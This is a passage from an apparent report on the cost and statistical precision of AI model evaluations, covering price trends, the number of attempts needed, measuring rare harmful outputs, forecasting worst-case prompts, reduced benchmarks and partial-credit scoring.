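Both trends can be true because they describe different models. If evaluating today's best model costs $1,000, then in a year some model will probably achieve the same score for $100 to $200, but evaluating the new best model will cost $3,000 to $18,000. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Gundlach and colleagues associate roughly half of the progress in scores with higher spending. The evidence is weaker for software engineering, where they had only 21 price points.

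Prices since then fit the same pattern. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1's score on Artificial Analysis's index at about 40% of the cost per task. Opus 5.5 led the new version of the index in late October at $10.04 per task, and Fable 5.2 overtook it in November at $26.54.

In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier argues that evaluators should pay for expensive tests of the best models because those models' capabilities soon become cheap. Once many more people can afford a capability, it could have large effects on society, and anyone who didn't test for it early may be unprepared. Cottier estimates that thorough, timely evaluation could cost millions of dollars a year.

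The argument relies on prices falling quickly. Cottier estimates that they fall by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. The later estimate, which accounts for newer models using more tokens, is a factor of 5 to 10. Even at that slower rate there is little time to prepare, because a task that costs $26.54 today would cost between $2.65 and $5.31 in a year, and about a dollar or less in two.

Early warning usually requires less precision than comparing similar models, so it costs less. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $26,500 at Fable 5.2's average price and show which tasks the model can do reliably, sometimes or hardly ever. A million dollars would pay for 37 tests of that size.

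An evaluator who wants a precise comparison and has no urgent decision to make has more reason to wait for prices to fall. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. After a drop that size, the same budget pays for five times as many attempts, which cuts the standard error by more than half.

### The price of a 1.3-point gap

The two simulated models in an earlier section were 1.33 points apart, and ranking them correctly about 95% of the time took 5,970 attempts per model. Halving the standard error would take 23,880. The cost for one model depends almost entirely on the kind of attempt:

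| Price of one attempt | 5,970 attempts | 23,880 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 (long maths solution, Muse Ember) | $60 | $240 |
| $0.14 (average index task, Muse Ember) | $840 | $3,300 |
| $1.84 (average run, Holistic Agent Leaderboard) | $11,000 | $44,000 |
| $26.54 (average index task, Fable 5.2) | $158,000 | $634,000 |

Comparing two equally priced models doubles each figure. The number of attempts comes from a simulation of maths questions, so agent tasks with a different mix of difficulties would need somewhat more or fewer attempts.

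At one cent per attempt, the evaluator may as well pay for the extra precision. At $1.84, the basic comparison costs about $22,000 for both agents, and halving the standard error adds $66,000. The company in the earlier example saved $200 a month for each point of improvement, so choosing the better of these two agents would save it about $270 a month. Even if the basic comparison prevented a wrong choice, the savings would take almost seven years to cover its cost.

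Time can also be a constraint. An average index task on Fable 5.2 takes 44 minutes, so running 5,970 of them in sequence would take about six months. Evaluators avoid this by running many tasks at once. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of virtual machines, which cut their evaluations from weeks to hours.

The price of an attempt also affects how an evaluator should divide the budget between questions and attempts. Suppose a new question costs $100 to write and check, only one model will be tested, and the noise is similar to that in the LeetCode experiment. The formula from the previous section gives about 58 attempts per question if each attempt costs one cent, four at $1.84, and one at $26.54. For the most expensive agents, writing a new question can cost less than running four more attempts at an existing one.

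### Who can't afford it, and whether shared logs would help

Ndzomga describes the cost of agent evaluation as a barrier for independent researchers and small labs. Hugging Face says the same of university groups, government AI safety institutes and journalists, and notes that one pass of GAIA can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. Running PaperBench three times on each of six models would cost about $171,000.

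If only AI companies can afford reliable tests of the best models, outsiders have little chance to check the companies' results. Even the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had help from a company whose models it tested. Kapoor and colleagues thank OpenAI for credits to run its models, and charitable foundations for grants.

Hugging Face proposes that evaluators stop paying repeatedly for the same runs. A developer, a university group and an auditor may all test one model on one benchmark, and each may publish only an overall score. If the first published the result and full log of every attempt, the others could spend their money on new tests. The Every Eval Ever project provides a common format for such records and tools that convert existing logs to it.

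Because the leaderboard's records were shared, Ndzomga did not have to pay for its 242 evaluations again. Hugging Face calls the $46,000 total in Ndzomga's paper an independent reproduction of the leaderboard's costs, but the total comes from the leaderboard's own data. When results are published for each question, someone with a new agent could run only that agent and make a paired comparison with another team's results. This would halve the $22,000 bill for comparing two agents 1.3 points apart.

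Using each expensive evaluation twice would halve the cost. Hugging Face claims in an article that this would save more money than every method of shrinking benchmarks combined, but the article's figures show that choosing a smaller set of agent tasks saves at least as much, cutting costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Shared logs can't replace the first evaluation of a new model, which is usually the most expensive kind.

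Old logs may not match the model people use now. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without changing its name or telling customers. An auditor who doubts a developer's results will also want to rerun at least some of the tests.

Publishing everything can damage a benchmark, too. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents looked up the correct answer online, and public logs could give future agents more answers to find. Sixty percent of Artificial Analysis's index now uses private questions or answers. For those benchmarks, evaluators could still publish the scores and costs for each question under a code number, which would allow paired comparisons without revealing the questions.

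## Measuring rare successes and rare failures

Some evaluators need to measure events that almost never happen, such as a chat model giving instructions for a poison or a small model solving a very hard problem. A small standard error can be misleading here, because it may still be large relative to the probability being measured. If the true probability is 0.1%, 1,000 attempts give a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as the probability itself, and there is a 37% chance that the event won't happen even once.

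A better guide is the relative error, which is the standard error divided by the probability:

√(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)).

Bringing it down to 10% takes n = 100 × (1 − p)/p attempts. The costs below use two prices from the previous section, one cent for a long maths solution and $1.84 for an agent run:

| True probability | Attempts for a 10% relative error | Cost at $0.01 | Cost at $1.84 |
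|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | $1 | $184 |
| 10% | 900 | $9 | $1,700 |
| 1% | 9,900 | $99 | $18,000 |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | $1,000 | $184,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $1.8 million |

Measuring the rate of a rare event with a relative error of 10% requires seeing the event about 100 times, however rare it is. Comparing two models likewise takes more attempts as the event gets rarer. By the formula for two close models, detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 4,700 attempts per model, and detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 47,000.

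### When the event never happens

Even when an evaluator sees no failures at all, the result sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the exact version, n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), and warns that an observed rate of zero doesn't prove that the true rate is zero.

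If a company tests a customer-service agent 100 times and sees no serious failures, it can rule out only failure rates above about 3%. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance of passing all 100 attempts. Over 10,000 uses, that agent would fail about 100 times, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^10,000, or almost exactly 100%. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any failure in 10,000 uses is at most 5%, the company would need about 584,000 attempts without a failure.

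The rule also applies to successes. A model that fails all 16 attempts at a maths problem could still have a success probability of up to 17%, so it may be able to solve the problem.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same reasoning to eight published test suites, most of which try to provoke harmful answers. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight has 2,100. The table gives the chance that a model will produce no failures even though its true failure rate is the one shown:

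| True failure rate | 100 attempts | 520 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 81% | 37% |

Kaur disagrees with critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 attempts without a failure, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts. Ruling out a 0.1% failure rate takes 2,995 such attempts, more than any of the suites has prompts for.

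These figures assume independent attempts, but test prompts often come in families written from one template. If 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would provide only about as much information as 150 independent prompts. Kaur points out that an expert who tries a hundred attacks, adjusting each to the last reply, has run only one trial. The upper limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. A model could pass every AdvBench prompt and still fail often on kinds of requests that AdvBench leaves out.

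It also matters whether the rate counts prompts or answers. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic drew five answers per prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers can't calculate how often a user would get a harmful one.

### Three attempts per prompt or a hundred

Safety benchmarks typically use one to three attempts per prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested whether this is enough. Four models answered 90 prompts covering 18 kinds of risk, first three times each and then 100 times each at temperature 0. Another language model judged the answers. Estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 attempts per prompt. Going from three attempts to 50 on a set of 225 prompts would raise the cost per model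 from about $0.06 to $0.95.

With more attempts, every model had fewer prompts on which it never failed. Broadwater also reports a much wider gap between two models with 100 attempts per prompt than with three. They scored 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1 with three attempts, but failed on 7.8% and 19.5% of answers with 100. The number of attempts can't explain most of this change, because three attempts at the same 90 prompts estimate the same average as 100 do, only less precisely. Under Broadwater's scoring rule, which gives half credit for some failures, the second model's 100-attempt results come to about 0.88. If that were its true average, it would very rarely score 0.978 by chance with three attempts, so something else probably differed between the two rounds, such as the grading.

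The finding about 20 to 50 attempts applies to failures as common as the ones in this experiment. Even when Broadwater counted only plainly harmful answers, the two models' failure rates were 1.3% and 5.4%. With fifty attempts at a prompt, the chance of missing a failure is 36% if it happens 1 time in 50, 61% if it happens 1 time in 100, and 95% if it happens 1 time in 1,000. Until a failure appears, the estimated failure rate stays at zero and looks stable, so some of the stopping rules in a later section require more attempts when the estimate is near zero.

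Spreading attempts over many prompts helps reveal rare failures only if the failures are also spread across those prompts. Fifty attempts at each of 90 prompts give 4,500 attempts, enough to reveal a 0.1% failure rate that is the same on every prompt. But in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 82% of the combinations of prompt and model had no failures in three attempts, while several prompts produced failures all three times. If the most dangerous prompts are rare, more attempts at 90 ordinary ones won't reveal them.

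*The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends a much smaller minimum of three attempts per prompt, because the majority verdict from three attempts matched the majority verdict from 20 for 95% of prompts. But a majority verdict counts a prompt as safe even if it produces a harmful answer in nine of 20 attempts. The recommendation therefore suits an evaluator who wants to measure a model's usual behaviour rather than its rare failures.

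### Predicting success over many attempts

When measuring a small probability directly costs too much, an evaluator can make a few attempts at each question, fit a curve and project it to many attempts. Much of this work builds on Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, who ran models up to 10,000 times per problem. On programming contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B had a pass@1 of 0.02% and a pass@10,000 of 7.1%. The growth of pass@k often followed a simple curve,

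pass@k ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b)),

with values of a and b that depended on the model and the benchmark. The fit was noticeably worse for one set of formal maths proofs. A family of models called Pythia solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts, which left no curve to fit.

This slow growth is surprising at first, because the chance of failing k times in a row on a problem with success probability p is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. If Gemma-2B had a 0.02% chance on every problem, its pass@10,000 would be 86%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the slow growth by how success probabilities vary between problems. The easy problems are solved quickly, and further gains depend on the few with tiny success probabilities. If success probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, for example, the average share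 of problems still unsolved after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and still 1% after 99.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the curve takes Brown and colleagues' form for large k only if the number of problems with success probabilities near zero also follows a power law. One model's curve did not take this form when attackers tried to make the model answer harmful requests. Every request succeeded within the available attempts, so there were no very resistant requests to slow the curve down.

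This explanation suggests fitting the distribution of success probabilities instead of the pass@k curve. In simulations where Schaeffer and colleagues knew the true value of b, this cut the relative error in b about tenfold, or achieved the same accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times less computation. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues improve the fit. They assume that success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and choose the parameters that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. The prediction is then

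pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, which standard software includes. With α = β = 1, the success probabilities are evenly spread and the formula gives 1 − 1/(k + 1), as above.

The method needs very few attempts when its assumption holds. In one simulation, Kazdan and colleagues used 256 attempts on 64 problems to predict pass@1,000, with a typical error of 0.4 points. Schaeffer and colleagues' way of fitting the distribution was off by 17 points. But the simulated probabilities were evenly spread, so a beta distribution fitted them exactly. On real maths, programming and safety data, the new method's predictions were also the closest to results from 10,000 attempts per problem. The common alternative, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

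The beta distribution can fail when a benchmark contains a separate group of impossible problems. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a benchmark in which half the problems had a 30% success probability and the other half were impossible. The true pass@k levels off at 50%, but the method predicted a higher value when it had too few attempts at the impossible problems. A few attempts can't distinguish an impossible problem from a very hard one. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem fails 16 attempts in a row 98% of the time, yet has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts.

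*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that when k is larger than the number of attempts per question, different mixes of difficulty can produce exactly the same results but different values of pass@k, so adding questions isn't generally enough to determine pass@k. The paper applies this to four combinations of model and benchmark from Brown and colleagues' data. With 16 attempts per question, the results were compatible with a range of values for the share of questions still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The top of that range was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the bottom, depending on the combination. With 64 attempts, the uncertainty shrank to about 3% for the two maths combinations with the widest ranges.

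They also found a case where the beta distribution failed badly. On a set of 127 school maths problems, one model had success rates above 20% on all but one, which it solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. That problem accounted for nearly all the failures that remained after 1,000 attempts, and the fitted distribution underestimated them by a factor of at least 85. An evaluator who can't defend an assumption about the hardest problems can still give a lower limit for pass@1,000. If 20% of questions remain unsolved after 16 attempts each, pass@1,000 is at least 80% across the whole set, apart from sampling error.

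### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

A deployed model also receives prompts that the evaluator never tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how dangerous the worst of these prompts will be. They estimate each test prompt's probability p of producing a harmful answer, which can be above zero even if the evaluator has seen no failures. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, these points should often lie close to a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts.

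Here is an invented example, with the line drawn through just two points for simplicity. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by two thirds:

| Number of prompts | Harm probability of the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 26% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, which is the more dangerous kind of error. The average error was a factor of about 50, because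 some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes only a single pass through the model. Real harmful answers take many forms, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that sampled at least 100 answers per prompt. Three quarters of the time, the forecast correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer would exceed 50%, but it saves much less compute when each prompt needs that many samples.

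Many prompts can together carry a high risk even when the worst of them carries little. If 10,000 prompts each have a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, by drawing probabilities from the measured distribution and its projected tail.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the forecast of the worst prompt. The points must stay close to a straight line well beyond the test data, and the test set must include the kinds of prompt that will cause the worst failures. If one prompt in a hundred million is of a dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, so the line will describe only ordinary prompts. Ten billion uses will contain about a hundred of the dangerous kind.

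They tested the method on real users' prompts that were marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Jones and colleagues had generated all the prompts for a given substance from one instruction, so their prompts were probably more alike than real users' are, which may explain their better results. Neither experiment covers attackers who change their methods after a model's release.

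### Sampling the rare event more often

Importance sampling makes the rare event common and then corrects for the change, which avoids projecting a curve. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from an altered model that is more likely to produce harmful ones. It then weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

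Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time and the altered one 50% of the time. If every harmful answer becomes exactly 500 times as likely, each counts as 1/500 of a failure, and 100 attempts with the altered model give the same 10% relative error as 100,000 with the original. In practice the reduction is smaller, because some harmful answers become more likely by a larger factor than others. If the altered model rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original does produce, the estimate will usually be too low.

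*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model rather than an altered one, periodically shifting attempts towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. Importance sampling requires the probabilities of whole answers, and this method requires the ability to continue partial ones, so an outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read replies may be unable to use either. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous, even during a test.

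## Cheaper measures: fewer questions and more informative scores

An evaluator who can't afford enough attempts can use a proxy, a cheaper measure that stands in for the one they want. With some proxies, the evaluator runs only a small part of the benchmark and uses earlier models' results to estimate the score on the rest. With others, the evaluator records more about each attempt than whether it passed. Either kind can cut the cost several-fold, but it may also have errors that more attempts won't correct.

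### Choosing questions from past results

Large benchmarks contain a lot of redundancy, because a model that gets one question right will usually get certain others right too. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, find these groups using only the results of models that have already taken the whole benchmark:

1. For each question, list which of the earlier models answered it correctly. With 300 earlier models, each question has a list of 300 ones and zeros.
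2. Sort the questions into, say, 100 clusters with similar lists, using a standard algorithm called k-means.
3. Keep the question nearest the centre of each cluster, known as its anchor.
4. Give each anchor a weight equal to its cluster's share of the benchmark.
5. Ask the new model only the anchors, and add up the weights of those it gets right.

If three clusters hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the questions, a model that gets the first and third anchors right and the second wrong has an estimated score of 70% (50% + 20%). The clusters depend on where the clustering algorithm starts, so *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) runs it from five random starting points and keeps the best result.

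Two questions can have similar lists by coincidence, and the pattern may not hold for an unusual model. When Polo and colleagues tried this version on 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology and finance, its errors grew. They had more success with item response theory, which psychologists developed for standardised exams. In its simplest form, the theory gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets

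probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a × θ)),

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a and b are both 1, a model with an ability of 0 has a 27% chance of answering correctly, one with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance, and one with an ability of 3 has an 88% chance. Polo and colleagues give each model several abilities, since one question may depend on mathematics and another on knowledge of law.

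Software estimates all these values from the earlier models' results. The evaluator then clusters questions by a and b instead of by the raw lists. After the new model answers the anchors, the evaluator finds the ability value that makes the model's answers most likely and uses the formula to predict its results on every question it wasn't asked.

Evaluators can also choose questions without past results, for example by clustering the questions' text. According to *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers by Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), this avoids having to test many models in full. But questions that look different may still test the same ability.

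### Where the early savings came from

The first methods greatly reduced the computation that evaluations need. According to Hugging Face, Perlitz and colleagues (2023) cut the computation for HELM, a 42-scenario test from 2022, by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. In the same year, the Anchor Points method ranked 87 combinations of model and prompt on an older set of language tests using between 1 and 30 examples. Polo and colleagues then estimated MMLU scores from 100 of the test's 14,000 questions. The average error was about 2 points, and only one of 99 test models had an error above 4 points.

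Most of the 140-fold saving on MMLU comes from accepting a less precise score. For a model that scores 50%, the result will be off by about 4 points on average with 100 random questions, and by about 2 with 400. Random sampling alone could therefore have cut the benchmark from 14,000 questions to 400, a factor of 35. Choosing the questions carefully cut the number by a further factor of about four, to 100. That is still a useful saving, but an average error of 2 points is too large to tell close models apart.

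Polo and colleagues also calibrated their method on older models and tested it on newer ones, with similar errors. But in their MMLU example, the test models all came out within about three weeks, so they were probably not much stronger than the newest models used for calibration. Polo and colleagues warn that errors could grow if capability rises rapidly, and recommend updating the chosen questions regularly.

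### Models stronger than the ones before

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested this directly. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models. In one experiment, they calibrated the methods on a random three quarters of the models and tested them on the rest. In the other, they calibrated on the weaker half and tested on the top 30%, which is closer to the position of someone evaluating a new leading model. These are the average errors, in points, with 50 questions per model:

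| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Weighted anchors | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Item response theory, blended with anchors | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 such regressions | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Random questions with a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression was the most accurate method for similar models but among the worst for stronger ones. It learns how weaker models' results on the 50 questions relate to their full scores, and probably pulls a stronger model's estimate back towards the scores it was fitted to. Asking more questions barely helped. With 200 questions, the plain average was off by 2.0 points and regression by 11.1. Item response theory was much more accurate than regression for the stronger models, but it no longer beat random questions.

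For models similar to those already tested, using past results can reduce error more than doubling the number of questions. In Zhang and colleagues' averages, the best regression was off by 2.7 points with 50 questions, while a plain average of 100 questions was off by 3.3. This contradicts their conclusion that random sampling with twice as many questions beats every other method, even for similar models.

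The method in the last row of the table, augmented inverse propensity weighting, uses earlier models' results but doesn't require them to predict the new model's results well. It predicts the new model's result on every question from those earlier results, then uses the predictions to check whether the random sample was unusually easy or hard. Suppose the model scores 60% on the sample, and the predictions average 55% for those questions and 52% for the much larger number it wasn't asked. The sample was probably 3 points too easy, so the estimate becomes about 57%. If the predictions are useless, the correction averages out to zero. For stronger models, the method reduced the average error by 12.6% with 50 questions, about as much as asking 30% more questions would, but by only 2.3% with 200.

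*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on a wider range of tests. On 44 text benchmarks, keeping 10% of the questions gave an average error of 3.2 points for random subsets, 3.3 for the tinyBenchmarks method and 6.8 for Anchor Points. Random subsets are usually good, but a few are much too easy or too hard. These shift nearly every model's score in the same direction because the same questions tend to be hard for most models.

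Their method, BestRand, therefore runs a few cheap models on a pool of questions, draws many random subsets of the pool, and keeps the subset on which the models' average scores come closest to those for the whole pool. This lowered the error to 2.7 points, an improvement that would otherwise take about 40% more questions. In tests with stronger, newer or unfamiliar models, BestRand's error was on average 21.8% lower than that of competing methods.

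When an evaluator relies on past results, the strongest earlier models are the most useful. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that removing them from the reference group did far more damage than removing the weakest. Adding a few results from the new model can help more than adding further old models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found this when predicting 27 newly released models' scores on whole benchmarks from older models' scores and one, five or ten results for each new model.

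### Agent benchmarks shrink less

Agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks to remove. The tinyBenchmarks version of MMLU has 100 questions, while five of the eight agent benchmarks that Ndzomga studied have fewer than 100 tasks to begin with. An agent's results also depend on its scaffold, so a subset must work for new scaffolds as well as new models. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) treats an agent's ability as the sum of a value for the model and a value for the scaffold, and this predicted results well for unseen combinations of the two.

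Ndzomga's simpler rule is to keep only the tasks that past agents completed in 30% to 70% of attempts. In item response theory, the information a task gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and about 0.05 at 5% or 95%. A task that nearly every agent fails costs as much to run as any other, and often more, but does little to show which agent is better.

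The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks, which reduces costs by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. Hugging Face rounds this to 2 to 3.5. For a typical agent, the rule saves about $95 on the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified and $189 on Online Mind2Web.

The reduced benchmark ranked agents in nearly the same order as the full one. Spearman's correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings where 1 means identical, averaged 0.94 and was never below 0.87, while some random subsets of the same size fell to 0.54. Predictions of the scores were much less reliable. The best methods explained 90% of the variation in scores when Ndzomga left out one agent at a time, but only 65% when all the agents using one scaffold were left out, and 54% when a random fifth of the agents were. Ndzomga therefore recommends publishing a ranking from the reduced benchmark, not a score.

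With a new scaffold, the best methods still put about one pair of agents in ten in the wrong order, though most of those pairs were probably close. A smaller benchmark can therefore separate strong agents from weak ones even when it can't show which of the top two is better.

On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, only four of 65 tasks fell in the middle range, too few for a stable ranking. The method also needs full results from five to ten agents to start, and closer to 15 for stability. A large jump in capability can make the chosen tasks outdated. If a new agent completes nearly all of them, the informative tasks become the ones that used to be impossible, which the subset leaves out. Ndzomga advises rerunning the full benchmark when this happens.

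### How many tasks a decision needs

Someone choosing between two agents needs to reach the same conclusion as the full benchmark, but doesn't need to reproduce their scores. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, measured how many tasks this takes by replaying finished evaluations. For each pair of agents, Huang hid the results, revealed them in hundreds of different orders, and checked what an evaluator would have concluded at each stage.

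The evaluator in the replay could decide that one agent was better, decide that it wasn't, or leave the comparison undecided. It decided only if at most 5% of random resamples of the revealed tasks contradicted the decision. The tasks also had to cover every group in the benchmark, such as each software project, roughly in proportion to its size. Huang counted a share of the tasks as sufficient if no more than 5% of decisions were wrong in either direction, no more than 5% came before the groups were covered, and no more than 25% of comparisons were left undecided.

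The table shows the smallest sufficient share, depending on how large a lead the evaluator requires:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Any lead | More than 5 points | More than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps through code) | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| τ-bench | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 500 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | not by 95% | 55% | 35% |

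On AppWorld, 88 tasks were enough, while SWE-bench Verified needed about 450. Using too few tasks mainly left comparisons undecided rather than producing wrong decisions. With a quarter of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, the error rate was already acceptable, but 94% of comparisons were still undecided. Reporting only the error rate would make the smaller test look more reliable than it was.

The coverage rule probably explains much of this. On SWE-bench Verified, 54 of the 78 pairs of agents differed by more than 10 points, and a quarter of the tasks should often be enough to detect a gap that large. On SWE-bench Lite, 75% of the tasks were enough to detect any lead once each software project could fall one task short of its quota.

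The full benchmark can also pick the wrong winner. When any lead counts, one task out of 300 can decide the result, and a second run of the same agents might reverse it. If a subset disagrees with the full benchmark on such a close result, the full benchmark may be the one that is wrong. Requiring a lead of 5 or 10 points removes many of these near-ties, which is presumably why SWE-bench Lite then needed so many fewer tasks.

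Running only the cheapest tasks worked badly. On τ-bench, the cheapest quarter of tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost, but it never properly covered the benchmark's three customer service areas. The cheapest tasks also failed to show the lead in four of the five comparisons where one agent was ahead by more than 5 points.

### Partial credit

Another way to save money is to learn more from each attempt. Khanal and colleagues give the example of two agents that fail the same ten-part task, one after completing eight parts and the other after completing one. Pass-or-fail grading gives both a zero. Khanal and colleagues instead give partial credit by adding up the weights of the completed parts. For a task about fixing a slow database query, finding the cause is worth 0.25, reducing the number of queries 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20.

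For a given average, graded scores between 0 and 1 are never more variable than pass-or-fail scores. Let X be the score of one attempt and μ its average. X² can't be larger than X when X is between 0 and 1, so

variance of X = average of X² − μ² ≤ μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ),

and the right-hand side is the variance of a pass-or-fail score with the same average. If an attempt consists of ten equal parts, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.025. The same standard error then takes a tenth as many attempts.

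Miller points out that the usual pass-or-fail formula, which the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 mistakenly applied to such scores, overstates their standard error. The correct standard error is the standard deviation of the actual scores divided by the square root of their number.

A smaller variance doesn't guarantee a saving, because the gap between two models may shrink as well. Suppose passing a task requires completing all ten parts, and a better model is slightly more likely to complete each one. If q is the chance of completing one part, the pass rate is q¹⁰. Dividing each score's variance by the square of its gap shows how many times as many attempts pass-or-fail grading needs:

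| Pass rate | Average share of parts completed | Attempts with pass or fail, compared with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 1.05 times |
| 50% | 93% | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 79% | 3.5 times |
| 1% | 63% | 17 times |

Partial credit therefore helps most on tasks that agents almost never complete, and Khanal and colleagues use it as their main measure for such tasks. The real savings are probably smaller than in the table, since the parts of a task are rarely independent. For example, an agent that misdiagnoses a fault will probably fail every later step. If all ten parts always succeeded or failed together, partial credit would add no information.

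Partial credit can also change which model ranks higher. A model that completes nine-tenths of every task scores 90% but never finishes one. A model that finishes half of its tasks and achieves nothing on the rest scores 50%, but it is the better choice for a customer who needs finished work. Detailed grading also costs money, such as $66 per attempt for PaperBench.

### Answer probabilities and continuous scores

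On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can sometimes read the model's success probability directly. If the model gives the correct letter a 70% probability of being its next token, the score is 0.7. This involves no random sampling, so there is no prediction noise, and one reading gives as much information as sampling an unlimited number of answers.

In Miller's example with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, this reduces the variance per question from 1/4 to 1/12. The effect on a paired comparison is larger. If the two models' probabilities have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference falls from 5/12 to 1/12, so the comparison takes a fifth as many questions.

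This doesn't work for a model that reasons at length before it answers. The probabilities of its answers depend on the reasoning it has just written, which might differ on another attempt. The evaluator would have to average over many attempts, which the method was meant to avoid. The method also doesn't suit most agent tasks, because no single token decides success. Some companies don't provide the probabilities. The method is therefore most useful for short questions put to open models, including the small models that developers train to compare datasets.

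Right-or-wrong records also discard information when an evaluator is choosing a subset of questions. *Learning More from Less* (2026) clustered questions by continuous measurements taken from inside models. When it used right-or-wrong records instead, the rankings were less accurate and the errors were larger.

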